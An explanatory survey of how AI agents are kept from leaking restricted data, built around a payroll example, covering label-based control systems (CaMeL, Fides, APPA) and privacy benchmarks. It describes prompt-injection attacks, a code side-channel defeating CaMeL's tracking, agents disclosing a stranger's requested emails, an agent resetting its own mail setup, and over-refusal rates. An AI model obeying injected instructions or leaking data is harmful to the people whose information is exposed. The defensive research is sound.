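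For a single answer, this is the same test as the audience check, because an audience is inside every reader set exactly when it is inside their intersection. Labels also work over several steps. Suppose the agent saves notes on the salary table, and next week a second agent makes a chart from those notes. A list of the files the second agent opened would not include the table, but if the notes kept their label, the chart gets it too.

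The owners' lists matter when someone wants an exception. If Omar owns the salary table and Dana owns the summary, the full label on the answer is

{Omar: Dana, Omar; Dana: Dana, Omar, Priya}.

Dana can change her own reader list, but only Omar, or a program with his authority, can add Priya to his. Dana's consent therefore isn't enough in Myers and Liskov's model, just as it isn't under originator control. A plain reader set of {Dana, Omar} would also block the post, but it wouldn't record whose permission was missing.

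The lattice can also protect some combinations of data. In an example from Denning, a database puts names in one class and salaries in another, so that only someone cleared for both can see who earns what. But the lattice can't protect a combination of data that Priya is already allowed to read, such as the departmental totals and the staff directory that together reveal Omar's salary.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

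In an ordinary program, software can trace which variables went into a result. With a language model, any part of the input could affect any word of the output, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. CaMeL and Fides therefore both try to keep restricted or untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions.

CaMeL and Fides build on Willison's dual-model pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) summarises. A *privileged* model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A *quarantined* model reads that data and returns values but has no tools, so it can't send an email or open another file even if a hidden instruction misleads it.

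CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, adds code to this pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. For Dana's question, a simplified version might be:

```
summary = read_file("budget summary")
table   = read_file("salary table")
answer  = ask_quarantined("Why did payroll rise in March?",
                          summary, table)
post_message("budget-channel", answer)
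```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy. Here `answer` depends on both files, so only Dana and Omar may read it. If the policy requires every channel member to be a permitted reader, the interpreter blocks the last line.

Suppose an outsider has hidden an instruction in a spreadsheet comment, telling the agent to email the table to a stranger. The quarantined model might write nonsense into `answer`, but it can't add a line to the program.

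Protecting the plan doesn't by itself protect the data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL without policies still separates its two models but doesn't check data flow. When Dana asks about payroll, nobody is attacking the agent and the plan does what she asked, so only the policy keeps the salaries from Priya.

CaMeL gives up some flexibility in return. Agents often need to look at one result before choosing the next step, for example when finding out why payroll rose. CaMeL rules out this iteration, so it completes a smaller share of tasks, according to Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*.

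### Fides: hiding only what would change the label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, which keeps the usual loop in which a model calls a tool, sees the result and chooses again. Fides attaches a label with two parts to every message and tool result. *Integrity* is either trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted input makes a result untrusted. *Confidentiality* can be a set of permitted readers, and a result drawn from several inputs can be read only by people allowed to read all of them. The conversation also has a label, which covers everything the model has read so far.

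Before a tool call, Fides can apply two policies:

- **Trusted action:** a call with serious consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends information goes ahead only if everyone who will receive it may read it.

The second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can disclose. It can also cover recipients who aren't on any membership list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a blog post on putting Fides into practice, suggests treating links to unapproved websites, which a check on chat members would miss, as public channels. But data could still get out through an approved website that passes it on to an attacker.

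In the paper, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. This makes sense in a private chat. In Dana's channel, the salaries would leak through the reply, so a designer would have to check replies too, which the system allows.

*Hidden variables* keep restricted data from affecting everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose Dana tells the agent to send the salary table to Omar and then confirm in the channel that it has done so. If an ordinary agent with labels reads the table, its whole conversation becomes readable only by Dana and Omar, and it can't even post "Sent". Fides compares the label on each tool result with the label on the conversation. When the result is more restricted, the model sees only a name for it:

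1. The agent reads the salary table. Fides stores the contents and shows the model `#read_file_0`.
2. The agent sends `#read_file_0` to Omar. Fides fills in the contents and checks that Omar may read them.
3. The agent posts "Sent" in the channel. The conversation still has its original label, so the post goes through.

The labels can apply to single fields, so the model might see who sent an email but not the text.

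Sometimes the model needs information from the hidden data before it can continue. It can open the variable, which restricts the conversation from then on. Or it can use *constrained inspection*, in which a quarantined model reads the data and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Fides records the form in the label, so a policy can place fewer restrictions on a yes-or-no answer, which contains at most one bit of information. In an example from the paper, the agent first checks whether any recent email requests a meeting. If so, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and Fides passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model.

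A one-bit limit protects better against injected instructions than against leaks, because a single bit can reveal a secret, such as whether Omar is about to be dismissed. Zhou and Zhang raise a similar problem with approvals. A "yes" to whether a draft may leave the company contains very little information, but if it comes from the wrong source, confidential data goes out.

### Results on AgentDojo

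AgentDojo is a benchmark that puts agents in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments and tries to hijack them with prompt injections. Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. The percentages below show the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
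|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Fides, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts are based on the researchers' own review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against Fides with checks, but the researchers judged that none of them was real.

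The checks stopped every attack even without the rest of Fides, but they cut the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%. With its variables, Fides completed 50%. Its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a model better at reasoning, partly because GPT-4o often confused variables or failed to use the quarantined model. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller with current ones. Some of the loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

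Garby and colleagues report that turning on policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks. Fides's rate fell by about a fifth on the same suite, from 65% to 52.5%. The comparison is loose because the two teams ran their tests separately, and Garby and colleagues built a rival system, LLMbda. Their own agent performed as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs with enforcement always on.

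None of this is strong evidence about Dana's channel. AgentDojo tests whether an outsider can hijack an agent, but Dana's request is honest, and the problem is who would see the answer. Costa and colleagues also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when its readers were restricted, and they didn't test constrained answers.

### When labels accumulate

Each new source can shrink an answer's reader set but never enlarge it. Suppose Dana asks the agent to check the salary table and send her the result privately. Later, in the same session, Priya asks about the travel budget. The salary table is still in the model's context, so the system labels the new answer {Dana, Omar} and blocks it from reaching Priya, even though it uses only facts from the budget summary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's context label "can quickly become too restrictive."

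An example in the Microsoft post has the same problem. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex is allowed to read both emails, so once the agent has read them, it can't send Marco anything without approval. This prevents a leak, as Microsoft says, but the same label would also stop the agent from thanking Marco for his message.

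As an alternative to hidden variables, *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent open a temporary branch of its conversation, read restricted data there and return only an answer in a fixed form. The main conversation keeps its old label. In Dana's case, the agent could open a branch in the morning, send her the figure from there and discard the branch, leaving nothing to block Priya's question in the afternoon.

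The agent has to branch before it reads data that would block its message. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label blocks a message, reading more data cannot unblock it, because reading can only shrink the set of permitted readers. To send the message, the agent then needs either an approval or a trusted program that removes the sensitive parts.

Before a tool runs, they also check what it will read. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. A system that checks only what the agent has already read would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the email had been sent.

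In tests of APPA, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for attacks like those tested could still be as high as about 0.23% (3/1,320). An attacker who studied the defence might succeed more often. The corresponding author works for Archestra, a vendor.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the answer. *GIF* (2026) scores how strongly each earlier piece of text affected each piece of output. Priya's answer about travel might then lose the salary table's label. But a score can be wrong, and in GIF a language model makes the final decision to allow or deny. For salaries, a separate branch seems better because it doesn't depend on an estimate. Labeling parts of one conversation separately could also help, though *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how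 to choose those parts of the model's context as an open challenge.

### Sources without labels

All these systems depend on someone knowing who may read each source. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with labels or that software can infer them. They take an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, and concede that people may have shared it more widely. A label that lists too many readers is more dangerous than one that lists too few. As with the audience check, if a file is open to too many people, its label lets an agent post it to them.

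When a label is missing, the designer has to choose a default. Microsoft now offers Fides in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. That version treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, an agent could therefore send the salaries it reads there to anyone. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

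Kravchenko and colleagues treat a missing label as unknown. The agent can work with the data, but when it tries to send the result, the system must establish a label or block the message. This is safer, but a company that has labelled few of its tools would see many blocked messages at first.

GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues built for personal assistants, stores the user's private facts, such as a passport number, by name. The first time an agent is about to send one of these facts to a new recipient, GAAP asks the user for permission and saves the answer for later tasks. It still needs a description of each tool, because saving a file to cloud storage reveals it only to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to both the email provider and the recipient.

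GAAP also records past disclosures. Suppose a user's agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because GAAP has a record of the airline receiving the number, it treats the confirmation as possibly containing it and checks whether the friend may receive the number.

GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its tests and lowered task success by up to 10%. It works by asking the person whose data is at stake. In Dana's channel that person is Omar, not the user, so the company would have to send him the question.

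### What a refusal reveals

Blocking a message can reveal part of the secret. Denning described a program that deliberately breaks the rules so its owner can infer a confidential value from the record of aborted operations. Myers and Liskov preferred to check programs before running them because a failure at that stage reveals nothing about the data.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL. The first uses a step that the program skips. Adapted to Dana's company, it looks like this:

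```
high = True
flag = True
if omar_salary > 150000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    high = False
if high:
    post_message("budget-channel", "Hello")
```

If Omar earns more than 150,000, the program sets `flag` to false and CaMeL marks it as secret. The next step doesn't run, so `high` stays true and keeps its public label, and the greeting goes out. If he earns less, `high` becomes false and no greeting goes out. People in the channel can therefore learn whether he earns more than 150,000 from whether the greeting appears, even though it doesn't mention his salary. CaMeL misses this leak because it restricts a variable only when the program changes it. Denning had already described the trick and credited it to J. S. Fenton. A planning model is unlikely to write such code by accident, so the leak matters mainly if an attacker can influence the plan.

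The second leak comes from retries. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and the labels don't cover that loop. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it. Someone who controls the attempts could use each one to test whether Omar's salary is above a certain figure, halving the range each time. Finding a whole-number salary below 262,144 (2¹⁸) would take 18 attempts.

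LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label, addresses both problems. Developers write the whole agent in it, including any retry loop. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except through whether a program finishes, which can still leak a little in a single run. Fides doesn't provide this guarantee, because Costa and colleagues decided that blocking every indirect clue would leave an agent able to do almost nothing in public after reading a secret.

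In Dana's channel, information would usually leak in a simpler way, through the agent's explanation for refusing. If the agent posts that it can't answer because some members aren't allowed to read the salary table, Priya learns that the reason for the increase involves individual pay. The agent could give Dana the explanation privately instead.

### Telling Priya her own salary

Priya isn't in the salary table's reader set, so a strict system won't let an agent tell her what she earns. The company can solve this by labeling each row separately and listing Priya as a reader of her own. The agent then has to fetch only that row, for example with a database query. If a model reads the whole table to find the row, the answer gets the whole table's label.

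The total payroll cost depends on every row, so finer labels don't help, and somebody has to declassify the total. Myers and Liskov let an owner give a small program the authority to do this. In one of their examples, a password checker reads the secret password list and returns only whether a guess was right, and its author has judged that this reveals little enough. Omar could similarly approve a program that releases departmental totals, but only for departments with at least five people, because he is the only person in HR and its total would reveal his salary.

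For less routine actions, Kravchenko and colleagues tie an approval to one exact call. If Omar approves posting "Payroll rose because of sales bonuses" in the channel, the agent can post that sentence there once. The approval doesn't change any label, so the agent can't use it to post the bonuses themselves. This avoids the problem with the mail credential, which was meant for sending one summary to Alice but could also send it to Bob.

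The approver can also be a model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and approves the text only if it is unrelated to all of the records. This rule would block the payroll total too. A more permissive model could release the total, but the company would then rely on that model's judgement of what to share.

Another option is to treat a trusted request as permission. This approach assumes that if no untrusted data has influenced the agent, the user must have meant to share the information. The Microsoft post's sample policy for posting in Teams channels works this way. It allows the message if the conversation is trusted. Otherwise, it compares the channel's members with the permitted readers and asks the user about any member who isn't permitted.

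That policy stops an outsider from triggering a leak, but it would let Dana's agent post salaries where Priya can see them. Dana is a trusted user and the salary table is presumably a trusted source, so the system would never check the list of readers. A company with Dana's problem could use the same labels, but its policy would have to check the readers first.

### What products use so far

Microsoft has released the most, though much of it is experimental. It added Fides to Agent Framework in May 2026 as an optional feature. According to Microsoft, its confidentiality labels have three levels (public, private and user identity) and don't name readers. Three levels would be enough for Dana's three documents, because everyone who may read the board memo may also read the salary table, and everyone who may read the table may also read the summary. They wouldn't be enough if the company added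 disciplinary records that Omar may read and Dana may not. Dana may read the memo and Omar may not, so no ranking of the memo and the records would give both people the right access.

GitHub's MCP server can now label the content it returns, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can enforce those labels if a developer turns on an experimental setting. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Enforcing the labels stops the attack through the Pacman repository, because an agent that has read both a stranger's issue and private code can't post in public. But Microsoft notes that Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools so far, so it might not have stopped the agents that published internal screenshots.

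The closest match to Dana's channel is an open-source prototype gateway from Microsoft. Before an agent sends a message to a Teams channel, the gateway can look up the channel's members and compare them with the people allowed to read the message.

GitHub also has a separate system, Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on a repository's routine jobs. It lets maintainers hide comments and issues from an agent unless the author is trusted enough or a maintainer has endorsed them. A documentation agent could ignore posts from strangers, while one that sorts bug reports would have to read some of them. The system also labels data from private repositories, but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that it only tracks those labels and doesn't yet use them to block leaks.

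## Experiments on whether models judge who may be told what

Few products enforce labels yet, so when an agent with the salary table open answers a question in Dana's channel, it is often up to the model to leave the figures out. Researchers have tested this kind of discretion since 2023. In 2026 they began testing it in settings close to Dana's, with group chats, workplace roles and agents that several people share.

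### Contextual integrity

Most of these tests use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called *contextual integrity*. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that information should move only in ways that suit the setting it came from and follow that setting's norms. The theory distinguishes privacy from secrecy, so a patient who describes a symptom to a doctor loses no privacy, although the information has moved.

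Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or because a law requires it

Changing one or two of these can make a proper flow of information improper. Omar may report Priya's salary to the tax authority because the law requires it. If he mentions it to another analyst over lunch, he breaks a norm that many offices share, even though the sender, subject and fact are the same.

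A reader set records only who may receive the data, and the HIPAA minimum necessary rule adds the purpose. Nissenbaum's norms cover more because many of them are unwritten, such as the expectation that a friend won't repeat the details of your marriage. No administrator could list them all, but a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people treat confidences, so it might apply norms that no access list contains. Unwritten norms also make the tests hard to grade. The norms vary between countries and companies, and someone has to decide the right answer for each scenario.

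### From questions about privacy to actions

ConfAIde (2023) and PrivacyLens (2024) were simple early tests. In ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens compared what models say is private with what they disclose when they act, for example by sending an email. Models often identified information as private but disclosed it anyway, and they still leaked a lot when prompted to protect privacy.

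*AgentDAM* (2025) moved the test to working copies of websites. The agent receives an instruction and a collection of the user's data, and an evaluator checks each action for private data that the task didn't need. The evaluator can therefore catch private data that the agent types into a form halfway through, even if the final result shows no leak. This standard is closer to the minimum necessary rule than to Nissenbaum's theory, because it is based on what the task needs and not on what the recipient should know.

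### Leaks that build up

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that remember a lot about one person. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts about matters such as money, health and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan, and sharing a fact could be necessary for one task and improper for another. GPT-5 labelled the facts while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so the test covers fairly clear cases.

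One experiment gave models five attempts at each task. It measured the share of necessary facts a model passed on, and the share of facts it revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of such facts at least once and passed on 56.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-4o revealed fewer (14.8%) but also passed on fewer of the necessary ones (44%).

The word "ever" makes a large difference. If a fact has a probability p of leaking in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

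1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 200 messages has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. GPT-5's leak rate rose similarly, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task. A model that is careful in almost every message can therefore still be a poor safeguard for a lasting secret such as Omar's salary, because Priya needs to see it only once.

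The models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. In another example, a message to an HR benefits coordinator about a change in family circumstances included a divorce case number.

### Group chats

An assistant talking to a group has to judge whether each person present may be told each private fact it shares. With N recipients and K private facts, that is N × K judgments, and revealing one fact to one person who shouldn't know it is enough for a leak. If the assistant knows ten private facts about Dana and is talking to 19 of her colleagues, it has 190 judgments to get right.

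In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) built 562 workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20. The assistant has notes on that person's private circumstances, such as a health condition, and a colleague asks it a practical question, perhaps about taking on extra work. A good answer mentions the person's preference for a lighter schedule but not the illness behind it.

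To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers gave models the same material and told them either that one colleague would see the reply or that the whole group would. They also told the models who shouldn't receive the sensitive information. Six of the seven models leaked more often in groups, while one small model leaked slightly less often. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of the one-to-one cases and 26.7% of the group cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. When GPT-5.5 wasn't told who shouldn't receive the information, it leaked in 49% of the group chats.

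The researchers then asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was present, who already knew the fact, and whether it was suitable for the group. The small Llama models often misidentified who was present. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most leaks occurred in chats where the model either misjudged what was suitable for the group or answered every question correctly. When it answered every question correctly, the model seemed able to identify that the fact should stay private but disclosed it anyway, as in PrivacyLens.

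### Agents that a whole team shares

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company ServiceNow, is the closest test to Dana's channel. It has 265 scenarios in which a team shares an agent system to make a decision, such as who should take a job or whether a patient can go home. Two labels on each fact show whether the decision needs it and which team members may know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that they have a medical appointment.

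The researchers compared one agent that could read everything with several agents that each held one person's data and asked the others for what they needed. All the models had a strong instruction to put privacy first. The table shows the share of improper facts that an agent passed on in at least one of three runs and the share of decisions it got right.

| Model | Improper facts, one agent | Correct decisions, one agent | Improper facts, separate agents | Correct decisions, separate agents |
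|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.7% | 57.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 71.1% |

This is direct evidence that access limits help even when the model also tries to be discreet. Dividing the data cut the average rate across eight models from 36.8% to 19%, but it also made every model in the table less useful. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents sharing less of everything. Separate agents running these four models still exposed between 10% and 15% of restricted facts to the wrong colleague.

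These figures probably overstate what would reach an outsider, because the researchers counted facts in the agent's working summary, not its final answer. They also report that 80% to 100% of runs failed, but a run counts as failed if the agent misses one necessary fact, even if it leaks nothing.

A fact's connection to the task mattered more than its sensitivity. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. An agent answering Dana's question about payroll is thus unlikely to mention Omar's divorce, but much more likely to mention his bonus, which helps explain the payroll figures.

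With a shared memory, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol put fewer improper facts in messages to each other, because they could look things up instead of asking. But facts reached the wrong people more often overall, because other users' agents could read the memory. Visibility violations rose from between 15% and 28%, depending on the privacy instruction, to between 36% and 50%.

### Bosses, colleagues and pressure to be thorough

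Seniority also affects what models disclose. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gave agents 125 office tasks, each with four facts to pass on and four to withhold. GPT-5 revealed at least one sensitive fact in 36% of messages to a superior, 24% of messages to junior staff and 17% of messages outside the company. Other models also tended to leak more to superiors than to junior staff. The lower rate for outsiders is reassuring, but the results suggest that models treat senior people as entitled to more information, and an analyst's boss may have no right to know about her health.

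GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer. When the user also listed places to look, its violation rate nearly doubled, and it passed on slightly less of what the recipient needed. Dana might easily write "check everything, including the salary table" without meaning for the agent to repeat what it finds.

### A low leak rate can come from refusing

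An agent that does nothing leaks nothing. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, therefore measured leaks only among the tasks an agent attempted. If L is the share of all tasks with a leak and R is the share it refused, the adjusted rate is

L / (1 − R).

One experiment tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests involving a user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%, but GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the tasks and Opus refused 1.7%. Among the tasks they didn't refuse, GPT-5.4 leaked in 32.4% and Opus in 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included what the recipient needed in 96.6% of tasks but leaked in 98.3%.

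One request was to send a colleague called Nora a status update with the remaining items on the user's to-do list. Opus sent her all twelve, including the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner. The instruction was ambiguous, but a human assistant would probably have guessed that Nora wanted only the work items.

The average leak rate across the 15 agents was 67.9%, but the scenarios were harder than ordinary use because an automated search kept ones in which other models had completed the task and leaked. The researchers say the results are better for ranking agents than for predicting leaks. When they let Opus operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it sent or saved something, a higher rate than before but from very few runs.

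### Agents with email accounts

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had working email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it.

One researcher told an agent called Ash, which he didn't own, that he urgently needed some information about its email. Ash gave him a list of 124 messages with their senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text, it sent him nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

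The researchers had also planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of another agent, Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when asked for the whole email, it returned it with nothing blacked out. It had apparently reacted to the wording of the request and not to what the email contained.

Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5. Another agent, Doug, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When a stranger asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

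An agent can also go too far in protecting a secret. A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it reset its email setup with her approval. This cut off Ash's access to its mail but left the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

These cases show that such failures happen with real accounts, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and the agents had very few restrictions. The failures are confused deputy problems, although nobody needed to hide an instruction in a document. A rule that only the owner may receive text from the mailbox would have stopped the disclosures by Ash and Jarvis, however persuasive the stranger was.

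### Training models to be discreet

Developers can train a model to think about context before it writes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model reason about whether each disclosure is appropriate, and training that rewards it for doing this well. According to results quoted by Schneier in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), training on only 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosures without hurting task performance, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

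This training carried over less well to long memories. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a test on CIMemories with a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had at some point revealed about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, and the trained model about 21%. A newer method, SelfCI, kept the figure below 5%. That is a large improvement, but SelfCI's own developers reported it, and the model is far smaller than those most companies would use.

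Gupta and colleagues got worse results from PrivacyAlign, another small model trained for contextual integrity. In their workplace scenarios, it shared 76% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and left out a quarter of the facts it needed to share. They think this is probably because the model is small. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that a model with this kind of training will be discreet in its own workplace.

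Other training can undo the effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it add private details nobody asked for, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model to its own work should therefore retest how the model handles private information. Disclosure can also increase without any training, as in *Got a Secret?* (2026), where agents disclosed more after seeing other agents disclose things.

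### AirGapAgent: choosing the data first

*AirGapAgent* (2024) combines a model's judgement with a hard limit. One model, the *minimizer*, selects the user data that the task requires. The model that talks to the outside party receives only that selection, so nobody can persuade it to reveal the rest. This is like writing Walter's insurance letter in a separate session, except that a model, rather than a hospital protocol, chooses the items.

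In tests published in May 2024, AirGapAgent scored about 90% on both usefulness and privacy. Attacks that hijacked the conversation cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about 50%, but AirGapAgent withstood them. The models tested are now old, and the researchers used a language model to decide which facts were private.

The limit depends on the minimizer selecting the right data. If it wrongly includes Walter's divorce, no later step removes that detail. If it leaves out a drug that the insurer needs to know about, the writing model has no way to detect the omission. But the minimizer selects the data without contact with the outside party, so an attacker has much less chance to influence the selection. The design works well for letters and forms, where the task is clear at the start, but less well for Dana's payroll question, where the agent has to look through the data to find out what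 matters.

### Do fewer leaks mean less useful answers?

In most of the tests, attempts to reduce leaks also removed information the recipient needed. The measures differ between tests, so the figures below can be compared only within a row.

| Test and model | Change | Leaks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruzzetti and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Strict privacy instruction | 49% → 9% | 82% → 66% |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Instruction to reason about roles first | 28% → 22% | 93% → 85% |
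| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | PrivacyChecker, which filters the output | 25% → 6% | 97% → 78% |
| Goel and Gurevych, three models | Separate model that removes private details | 38% → 10% | 63% → 23% |
| Goel and Gurevych, three models | Instruction to name the recipient and what suits them | 52% → 16% of attempted tasks | 63% → 86% |

The last row is the exception, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Asking a model to state who will read the message and what is appropriate for that reader gives it a way to choose what to include, whereas telling it to put privacy first encourages it to write less about everything. Part of the gain may also come from GPT-5.4, one of the three models, which had refused many tasks before. Fu and colleagues tried a similar idea and found that it made the model somewhat less useful, so the result needs repeating with other models and tasks.

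The separate filter did badly because it had no information about the task. It removed between one and two items from each message on average, including ones the recipient needed. A filter for Dana's channel would need her question as well as the draft answer.

A test that counted only leaks would give a good score to an agent that left Walter's antidepressant out of the summary for his family doctor. In the study by Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of nine models, 15.8%, but passed on only 53% of the essential facts.

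### What simulated scenarios can't show

The experiments estimate how often a model leaks private facts in test situations, but a company's leak rate also depends on how often similar situations arise in real work, which nobody knows. Suppose they arise in one answer in a hundred, and the model reveals the private fact in 10% of those. Then one answer in a thousand contains a leak, and a company whose agents write 5,000 answers a day has about five leaks a day.

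The scenarios are also simpler than real office work. Most are short, invented and in English. Gupta and colleagues' scenarios each contain a single task, so they don't measure leaks from one task into another, as *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out. Their users are all honest and cooperative, unlike the researchers who tricked Ash. Agents could therefore leak more in real deployments than in the tests, or less, since a company's access limits may keep sensitive information from them.

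The marking is uncertain too, because language models judge most of the answers and people don't always agree with the labels. Human reviewers matched 80.6% of Gupta and colleagues' labels for who may know a fact, so some recorded leaks are open to dispute. A company could get more relevant results by planting files, like those that can test Copilot's exclusions, and having the people responsible for the data mark the answers.

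### Will better models need fewer hard limits?

There is a serious case that models will be trusted to judge who may be told what. Companies already rely on employees' discretion, since nothing stops Omar from telling colleagues what is in the salary table. If an agent became as reliable as Omar, it would be odd to restrict it much more tightly than him. Hard limits also block harmless payroll totals and miss the combination of permitted documents that reveals Omar's pay. A model with good judgement might catch that combination.

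Goel and Gurevych's test gives this view some support. Among agents that completed most of their tasks, adjusted leak rates ran from 14% to 98%. The agent at 14% shows that an agent can do useful work without leaking often, and other developers could presumably train their agents to leak as rarely.

More capable models haven't reliably been more discreet. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more of the essential facts but also leaked more sensitive details, perhaps because the smaller versions overlooked those details in long documents. Asking GPT-5 to reason harder made little difference. In Gupta and colleagues' test with one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 made the most correct decisions of the eight models but improperly shared about twice as many facts as GPT-6 Astra.

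The agent can't work out everything it needs to know by judgement alone. Even a very capable model can't tell from Priya's name whether Omar has cleared her to see salaries. Someone has to give it that information, and once the company has an accurate record of who may read the table, ordinary software can enforce it. A stranger can also argue with the agent about what it should disclose, as Ash's owner discovered, and the same weakness in a popular model would affect every company that uses it.

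Better models could therefore take over decisions where a mistake would do little harm and the people present are trusted, such as how much of a budget summary to quote. To protect the salary table, a model would have to be right in every message for years, while a check on the channel's members requires only an accurate list.
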